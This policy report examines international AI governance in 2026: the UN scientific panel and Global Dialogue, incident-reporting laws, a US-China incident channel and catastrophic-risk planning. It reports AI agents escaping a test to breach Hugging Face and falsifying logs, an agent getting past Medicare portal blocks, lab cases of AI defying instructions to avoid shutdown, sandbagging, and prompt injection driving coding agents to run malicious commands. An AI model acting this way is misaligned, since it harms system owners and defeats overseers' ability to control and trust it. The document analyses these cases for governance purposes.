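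More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, so more than 70 of its 193 member states abstained or did not vote. The panel members' terms run until February 2029. China, Germany and the United States have two panel members each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

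The resolution limits the panel in three ways. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can explain that current safeguards fail but should not tell governments which law to pass. It synthesises existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to test models or demand a developer's records. It also cannot cover military AI, which the panel interprets as ruling out military chemical and biological misuse. It could therefore study a criminal group that used a model to make a pathogen, but not an army that did the same.

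The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a similarly light mandate. It meets for up to two days a year, and its two co-chairs write a summary. The resolution gives them a more ambitious task only in 2027, when they must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance.

### What the panel found before the summer's incidents

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, AI systems had already violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Current oversight also works poorly on models that hide their abilities or recognise when they are being tested, because evaluators may record good behaviour that won't continue after release.

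The panel also worried about AI that helps build its successors. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on those that took eight. The panel treated these results as a minimum because models had improved since the tests. Faster progress would leave people less time to find a flaw in one generation of models before using those models to build the next.

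Its evidence on misuse is strongest for cyberattacks:

- On CyberGym, where an agent must reproduce known flaws in real software, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.
- Mozilla's Firefox browser went from roughly 20–30 security fixes a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, after developers began using advanced models to look for flaws.
- Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

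The Firefox figure is partly good news, because each fix closes a hole that an attacker could have used. But an attacker with the same model could find similar holes in software whose maintainers have no one to fix them. The 84% figure concerns a different danger, where the attacker doesn't need a powerful model because the victim is already running one.

The panel was much less certain about biological weapons. It found that AI is gradually reducing the expertise someone needs to develop and use a dangerous organism, but couldn't say under what conditions this might lead to a deliberately created pandemic. It listed the size of the risk as an evidence gap and gave no figure that a government could put in a law.

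According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa said the panel was deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific consensus. Members do not have to endorse every point. This method makes the warnings about control harder to dismiss as the view of one faction, but it may leave out risks that only a minority of experts take seriously.

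### The September brief on loss of control

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test in July, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief on the breach on 21 September. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) treats control as lost when people can no longer reliably steer, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own. This definition is broader than the one in the International AI Safety Report because it can include cases where people later regain control.

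Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These three factors closely match the Safety Report's conditions for loss of control.

The panel offered two interpretations of the breach. The simpler one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards have not kept up with capabilities. The more serious one is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better-isolated test environments would solve much of the problem if the first interpretation is the whole explanation. If the second is also true, isolation helps for now, but a more capable agent may find a way around it.

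The brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. People did stop the agents. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* also notes that the test had weak guardrails by design, so the breach is a better guide to what can happen inside a developer's own facilities, where companies routinely test models this way, than to how a product on sale would behave.

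Secretary-General António Guterres backed the brief the same day and encouraged frontier developers and safety institutes to engage with it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. He also welcomed the declaration led by Finland and Norway that called for human control of AI and for governments to explore a new international institution.

### How the panel compares with the International AI Safety Report

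Governments now have two international scientific assessments of AI, and both appeared in 2026.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Authors | More than 100 contributing experts, led by Bengio | 40 panel members, led by Bengio and Ressa |
| Role of governments | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser | The General Assembly appointed the members |
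| Control of the text | The experts | The panel, without UN review or approval |
| Scope | Capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities and risks of non-military AI, including jobs, languages and children's rights |
| Secretariat | Britain's AI Security Institute | UN technology office, with other UN agencies |

Bengio and colleagues cover fewer topics, so they can examine dangerous capabilities in more depth. This makes their report more useful to an official who has to design a test of a model's biological or chemical capabilities. A government that buys AI from abroad can learn more from the UN panel, which explains, for example, that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may miss local crimes such as mobile money scams in East Africa.

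Both reports found that developers and governments cannot measure or reduce risks well enough before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), describes a July discussion in which policy experts saw the two reports as part of a wider convergence on AI risks. The reports' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be, because Bengio leads both projects and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its central points. One of these is the dilemma that policymakers must either act before the evidence is complete or risk acting too late.

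The panel's main contribution is political. Its members, from countries including China, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, broadly agreed on a text that warns about losing control of AI. That agreement would make it harder for a diplomat from one of those countries to call the concern a Western invention.

Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others have questioned the panel's independence in Tech Policy Press. According to the title of their critique, which Tanner and colleagues list, the preliminary report does not establish that the panel is independent. Publishing the members' conflict-of-interest disclosures would help outsiders judge.

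Governments use the two reports in different settings. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, the director of Britain's institute, discussed the Safety Report with Bengio in February 2026. Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a key emerging risk. The UN panel formally presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The next informal plenary is due on 15 December 2026, and the panel's first comprehensive report will follow in 2027.

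### The first Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6–7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it.

They had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means gaining the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. This makes sense because a government with few AI engineers can do little about a self-replicating agent, but it can ask for training and cheaper computing power.

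The agenda covered AI's opportunities, unequal access, safety and human rights. Guterres called for global governance in his opening speech, and proposed a child safety pledge and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. Roberto Viola of the European Commission asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, who emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty.

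The meeting gave governments a shared account of the evidence but set no rules for developers. Under its mandate, the co-chairs had only to produce a summary. Some participants in the Brookings discussion called it the first genuine chance for governments in the global South to influence AI governance, while others found the talks too abstract.

China promoted cooperation on testing that week at a separate UN event, the AI for Good summit run by the International Telecommunication Union. There, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools. China is outside the network of government testers, so pooling tools could give foreign evaluators another way to compare their methods with Chinese ones, if the institutes that test frontier models take part.

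The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Any common understandings that governments reach will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins that September.

### The Security Council hears from developers

The limits on the panel and the Dialogue do not apply to the Security Council, which is responsible for international peace and security and can consider military uses of AI. The Council held a high-level meeting on the subject in September 2026. AP reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council on 23 September. Bengio also spoke.

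Two days earlier, the UN panel had given the Council a reason to be interested by suggesting that countries may need to treat AI safety as a shared security problem, not only as something for companies to manage. Its reason was that an agent's failure in one company could spread across borders.

The Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, which neither the panel nor the Dialogue can do. But a briefing creates no obligations, and the United States and China can each veto a resolution. The Security Council is therefore most likely to act on AI when both countries see the same threat, such as an armed group using a model to attack hospitals.

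### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is a treaty, so unlike the summit declarations and the UN's Dialogue, it creates duties under international law for the governments that ratify it.

A human rights treaty is best suited to harms with identifiable victims, such as a family that loses its benefits because of a faulty AI system. It fits catastrophic risk less easily, because if a model could help someone start a pandemic but nobody has used it that way, there is no victim to bring a case. A government could argue that protecting the right to life includes testing such models before release. But a framework convention sets general duties and lets each country decide how to meet them, so another government could reasonably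 disagree. Even if countries followed the convention closely, it would therefore be a weak substitute for specific rules on dangerous capabilities.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies later that year. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement at the conference a year later. The organization's tentative headquarters is in Shanghai, according to Tanner and colleagues.

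Chinese officials present the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation. That could attract governments that want affordable models and computing power, which Beijing already treats as part of AI governance. What the organisation would do about a dangerous frontier model is less clear. Cooperation on innovation could include shared safety tests, but a member could benefit from it for years without discussing loss of control over AI.

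Tanner and colleagues see the World AI Cooperation Organization as part of a Chinese effort to build alternative institutions for AI governance. This is awkward for China, which wants the UN to have the main role. The two aims can coexist if the new organisation handles practical cooperation and leaves common rules to the UN, but they would conflict if its members negotiated their own rules.

### Should every country have a seat?

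Universal bodies represent people who are affected by frontier AI but have no say in building it. The UN panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Many of these countries depend on models they cannot inspect or adapt. They may also have information that the testing institutes lack, such as how criminals misuse a chatbot in a language that its developer barely tested. Their governments would also find it easier to defend a rule at home if they had helped write it than if it had been written in Brussels or Washington.

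Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the United States rejects centralised global governance of AI. The objection has some merit against a world regulator that could license models, because one bad decision would apply everywhere and rival governments could influence what American companies build. It is much weaker against a panel that only assesses evidence and a meeting that only discusses it. But American reluctance still limits both, since most frontier developers are in the United States and the UN cannot make them share information.

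Rivalry is already dividing countries into groups. A few weeks before the signing in Shanghai, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington on a pro-growth approach to AI. The UN is one of the few places where members of both groups must listen to each other, though it can't make them agree.

A broad agenda also leaves less time for each subject. The Dialogue had two days to cover economic development, human rights and safety, so a warning about self-improving AI shared that time with problems that affect many more people now. Splitting the work would help. The full membership could discuss access and priorities while a smaller technical group dealt with dangerous capabilities, provided that other governments could see and question its findings.

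The panel published its brief about two months after the Hugging Face breach became public, which is fast for an international body. Governments are much slower. They agreed to create the Dialogue in September 2024, first met in July 2026 and will not seek common understandings until 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

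## What happens when an AI incident crosses a border?

If an AI agent breaks into a computer system in another country, the people who run that system may not find out for months. No treaty specifically requires the agent's developer, or the developer's home government, to warn them. California and the European Union have reporting laws, but the reports go to their own officials, and the laws don't cover many break-ins that hurt nobody. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but they have not published any rules for using it.

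### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI only found out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

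Hugging Face, the victim, told the public about the breach four days before the developer realised it was involved. Hugging Face has engineers who can detect and investigate an intrusion, but a small hospital may not. Falsified logs also make it harder for a developer to know what it should report. Developers could keep a second set of logs that the agents cannot alter.

### The Medicare portal, date by date

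In Australia, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around blocks on the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal publishes figures such as billing rates and the cost of medicines, but the agent reached files that were not public. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed at first. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls the incident possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

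Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives most of the dates. The August entry is less certain and comes from *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал сайт австралийского правительства*, an article on the Russian technology site The Geek.

- 18 June: the agent enters the portal.
- August: OpenAI discovers the access while reviewing its models' behaviour.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
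- 15 September: Services Australia reports the incident to the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency.
- 19–20 September: the prime minister's office learns of it.
- 23 September: the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public and announces an urgent review.

OpenAI gave notice 84 days after the access. If the August date is right, OpenAI learned of the access 44 to 74 days after it happened and gave notice 10 to 40 days later. A strict reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period. Shortening the first would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely or Services Australia to do the same with its portal. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

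The Australian government then took 13 more days to tell the public. Its handling of the email was part of the problem. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra.

The damage seems to have been small. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. But the review had found that its models "took actions we did not intend" while trying to look up answers on several Australian government websites and services.

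### Which laws would have required a report?

| Rule | What a developer or operator must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
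| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours from determining that one has occurred | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
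| EU Code of Practice | The same incidents, plus serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Same as the Act |
| Australia, Privacy Act | Breaches of personal information likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach | Information Commissioner and the people affected |
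| Australia, Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Cyber incidents affecting critical infrastructure | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 | Australian Signals Directorate |

California's law would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare access. Nobody died or was injured, and a breach of a statistics portal is far below the law's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The law also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but as far as is known, this agent evaded the portal's blocks, not OpenAI's.

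The same provision fits the Hugging Face breach better, if the agents falsified logs to mislead OpenAI. The provision exempts behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, but this evaluation was designed to test hacking skill, not whether agents lie to their developer. If the law applied, OpenAI's report was due by 4 August, 15 days after it identified its agents.

New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. It would have required faster reporting than California's for an incident that met its definition, but the Medicare access would probably have fallen outside that definition too.

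The EU's rules come closest to requiring a report. OpenAI signed the Code, which requires companies to report serious breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that their model was involved. Even if OpenAI found the Medicare access as late as 31 August, its report would have been due by 5 September. But the access caused none of the harms listed in the Act, so OpenAI could argue that it was not a serious incident. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) describes the agent as a research model, which would allow OpenAI to rely on the Act's exemption for research before release. Even if OpenAI had reported the access to the EU, the Act would not have required the EU to tell the Australian government.

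Australian law places the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data or runs the infrastructure. Services Australia could not report a breach it had not noticed, and the privacy rules would not have applied to files without personal information. Unauthorised access to restricted data is a crime in Australia, but criminal law doesn't require the person responsible to report it.

Probably no rule in the table required OpenAI to tell anyone about the Medicare access, and certainly none required it to tell Services Australia. A legislature could close this gap by requiring a developer to notify the owner of any system whose access controls its agent has bypassed, whether or not anyone was harmed. The owner could then check for damage the developer can't see. Limiting the duty to successful bypasses would spare developers from reporting every failed login.

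Another weakness is that the deadlines in California's law and the EU Code start when the company discovers the incident or its model's role in it, so a developer that rarely checks its agents' logs will have less to report. The deadlines work only if companies are also required to look for incidents. Most countries are further behind, since only about a quarter of those that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed have stable incident reporting.

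### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports. President Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's official account of that summit explicitly mentioned technology.

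In September the two governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, as part of trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) places it under the existing trade consultation mechanism. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the two sides. Economic officials already meet regularly, which helps, but they don't run the agencies that would investigate a cyberattack.

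Trump and Xi then approved the dialogue and an incident channel at their Washington summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
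| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. This difference is probably harmless, because the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general. The term could still cause trouble if the two governments wrote detailed rules without defining it. In ordinary English, "superintelligence" means something far beyond human ability, so an official might think the rules did not cover a fairly simple agent in a Chinese power company's network.

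The same summit sped up separate work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI agent hit a military network, officials would need to know which channel to use.

Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the channel was for "serious" incidents, a limit that neither September text contains. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he thinks either side should be able to warn the other promptly about incidents involving its own models.

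### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first refers to "any military decisions" and later says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to take part in each choice of target, while the second would allow a commander to approve an operation once and leave software to choose hundreds of targets.

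The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. China also said the leaders would draw up an action plan for their wider relationship, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, but such a plan need not cover incident alerts.

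Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders wanted AI regulations. In Shenzhen, however, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the meeting, his administration had tightened limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and Beijing objected.

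Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. By early December, neither side had publicly confirmed any results from that round. The channel therefore had political support from Shenzhen but no known operating rules.

### Who would answer the call?

The September texts don't define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Experts who spoke to VOA had different thresholds in mind. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic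 harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A Chinese version of the Medicare case would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

Triolo's lower threshold is better for a new channel. Officials would get practice on minor cases, and the receiving country could look for damage before it spread. But each government would have to admit to more failures by its companies.

Nobody has said publicly who will answer an alert, how quickly, or what must happen next. The White House text also gives no start date, as the Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Whether a channel works can depend on these details. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries had crisis lines.

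The governments must also learn about incidents before they can report them. Triolo told VOA that both would first need domestic systems that require major developers to report incidents. China already requires network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours. The United States has no general federal requirement for frontier developers to report incidents, so the federal government might have to wait for a company to volunteer information or for California to pass on a report. California's law lets state officials share reports with the federal government, but it gives developers up to 15 days to file them.

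A government may not believe even a quick warning. If an American agent entered a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have to decide whether Washington's claim of an accident was true or a cover for espionage. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Washington could offer the agent's logs, its instructions and a way to stop it, but would be reluctant if the logs revealed how the model worked. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

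Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. An alert system may still be possible, because each country benefits from warnings without having to slow its own developers. Other countries have even less to rely on, since the Paris Call's signatories agreed only to explore an early-warning mechanism.

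### How older alert systems work

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, have the most detailed procedure. Each country names an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. National authorities must assess an urgent health event within 48 hours of hearing about it, using four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
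- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notice.

An AI version could use similar questions without requiring that someone be injured first. The Medicare access was unusual and crossed a border, so it might have qualified on those two grounds alone. The round-the-clock contact would also be easy to adopt, and much better than a public mailbox. Diagnosis is harder to adapt because doctors in different countries can identify the same virus with a laboratory test, while perhaps only the developer can tell whether an agent acted on its own or followed a customer's instructions.

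The health rules have failed in two ways. WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak from public sources on 31 December 2019 and asked China for information the next day. China replied on 3 January, although the rules required a reply within 24 hours. In November 2021, South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. An AI developer or government that expects similar treatment will be tempted to delay reporting. Confidential reporting would help, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law for a similar reason.

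The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union announced only after Swedish monitors detected radiation. The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The country responsible for the facility must then "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the accident's time, location and nature. This model would suit AI well, because the warning goes to the countries that could be harmed and governments must also report private companies' accidents.

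Neighbouring countries can measure radiation themselves, but an AI agent's activity can look like ordinary internet traffic. Even with measurements, the convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents can fail. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no country ever gave notice of an accident. An AI treaty with the same duty to notify would face more denials, because the evidence would be weaker.

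Officials rate the severity of nuclear events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from level 1 to level 7. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one before. The scale also covers safety-barrier failures that release no radiation. An AI scale could do the same and give the Medicare access a low but visible rating, so regulators could notice if such cases became more frequent.

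Rating AI incidents would be more subjective than rating nuclear accidents, because there is no equivalent of a radiation dose to measure. Ratings can also lag behind events. Japan initially rated the 2011 Fukushima accident level 4 and didn't raise it to level 7 until a month after the accident began. A government should therefore warn other countries before it settles on a rating.

### A registry of planned responses

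All these systems concern what happens after something has gone wrong. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI policy neglects this stage. In their safety frameworks, developers mostly assume that their safeguards will work. If the safeguards fail, companies, cloud providers and governments may have to discuss their plans for the first time during the crisis.

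Mengesha accepts that prevention remains the best investment against existential risk. But he argues that even 99% reliable prevention will eventually fail, so extra effort may now achieve more if it goes into preparation. The market will not supply enough preparation, because the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit. He also cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When players did not know where the danger threshold was, cooperation collapsed, partly because nobody could count on the others to contribute.

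His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel writes scenarios, such as a model that copies itself to outside servers but does not improve itself.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
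4. Drills and real incidents lead to better scenarios.

If the panel had written a scenario in which a research agent enters a foreign government's website, OpenAI might have promised to alert the site's owner within a day, and Services Australia might have named the officials who would handle the alert. A reviewer comparing the two plans would have asked which address OpenAI intended to use, and a public mailbox would have looked inadequate before any incident occurred.

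The authority could reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Mengesha believes openness about plans could provide much of the benefit even without legal commitments, since actors who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still tell each other what they would do.

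Companies have good reasons to resist specific plans. A vague plan preserves their freedom and bargaining position with regulators and rivals. Triggers are hard to set because false alarms reduce trust and missed incidents let harm grow. Plans also go out of date unless someone keeps paying for monitoring and drills. Mengesha acknowledges these problems and adds that AI incidents don't fit neat categories the way disease outbreaks do. For example, a cyberattack could disable a biological laboratory's safety systems.

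An attacker who read the plans would learn which warning signs to avoid, so Mengesha would let the public see the scenarios but restrict the plans to the authority and the organisations that need them. For incidents that cross borders, those organisations would have to include foreign ones. A registry open only to American companies and agencies could improve the United States' preparedness but leave Services Australia no better prepared than it was on 18 June.

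## How does AI fit into existing frameworks for nuclear, biological and other catastrophic threats?

Governments mostly plan for AI as something that worsens older dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Treaties, inspectors and emergency plans already exist for many of those dangers, though they vary greatly in strength. They can still help against a pathogen or nerve agent that someone designed using AI, but they help much less against an AI system that escapes its operators' control.

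### AI in national emergency planning

All-hazards planning means building one system of warning, supply and rescue for every kind of emergency. In Britain it starts from the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The July 2026 edition covers 95 risks, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each one, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. Officials rate the pandemic scenario, in which up to half the population falls ill, as catastrophic in impact and 5–25% likely.

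AI gets no such score, because the UK government classes it as a chronic risk, one that does gradual damage over many years. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, covers AI and 25 other chronic risks. The government considered probabilities less useful for such risks, so it reviewed evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how one risk worsens another. The map for AI links it to bioweapon design and more sophisticated cyberattacks. Departments that assess sudden emergencies must then show how chronic risks affect them, so officials planning for a biological attack have to consider AI.

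This method works for AI as an amplifier of other risks, but not for an AI agent that suddenly shuts down a power grid. The analysis discusses AI's effects on jobs, bias, disinformation and an arms race, but its AI chapter doesn't discuss loss of control. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament in February, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not promise to add loss of control to the national register. He said the risk was in the AI risk register of the science department, which no longer exists. Defence Online (2026) reports that the national register's July edition added cyberattacks on water, data infrastructure and police systems, as well as a "digital resilience failure" based on the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

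According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a lead department owns each risk in the government's risk assessment and must make sure that plans exist for it. A separate entry for loss of control of AI would give one department a clear duty to plan for it. The government's best defence for not having one is that many emergencies have the same consequences. A hospital without electricity needs generators whether a storm or an AI agent cut the power. But generators don't help officials stop an agent that is still running.

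China's National Emergency Response Plan, which the country's leaders revised in February 2025, lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. The plan is general and leaves most operational detail to specialised plans. Listing AI gives ministries a reason to write a specialised plan for it, but doesn't show that they could carry it out.

### The American catastrophic risk law

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. It covers severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and threats from emerging technologies. The U.S. Code sets out what the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must do:

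1. Assess catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years and report to Congress.
2. Add a strategy to federal emergency plans for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe.
3. Test the strategy in an exercise within a year.
4. Report to Congress on the results within another year.

Planners must assume that critical infrastructure has failed, that state and local governments barely function, and that the military can't give much help. These assumptions would fit a severe AI-enabled cyberattack well. However, the Act gives the department no new powers beyond coordinating this work.

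The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, compared the evidence on six hazards for the two agencies in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used geological records to estimate that a supervolcano erupts about once every 15,000 years, but for AI they found little evidence or rigorous modelling and called the likelihood of catastrophe "deeply uncertain". They concluded that AI amplifies the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and could also destabilise infrastructure or leave people without meaningful power.

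They suggested ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, including human oversight in high-risk fields, monitoring after release, and keeping the ability to modify or withdraw a system. But under response and recovery they wrote "not applicable", because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. That entry is hard to reconcile with the Act's approach of having planners prepare for water and power failures regardless of cause. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 has made one pathway more concrete.

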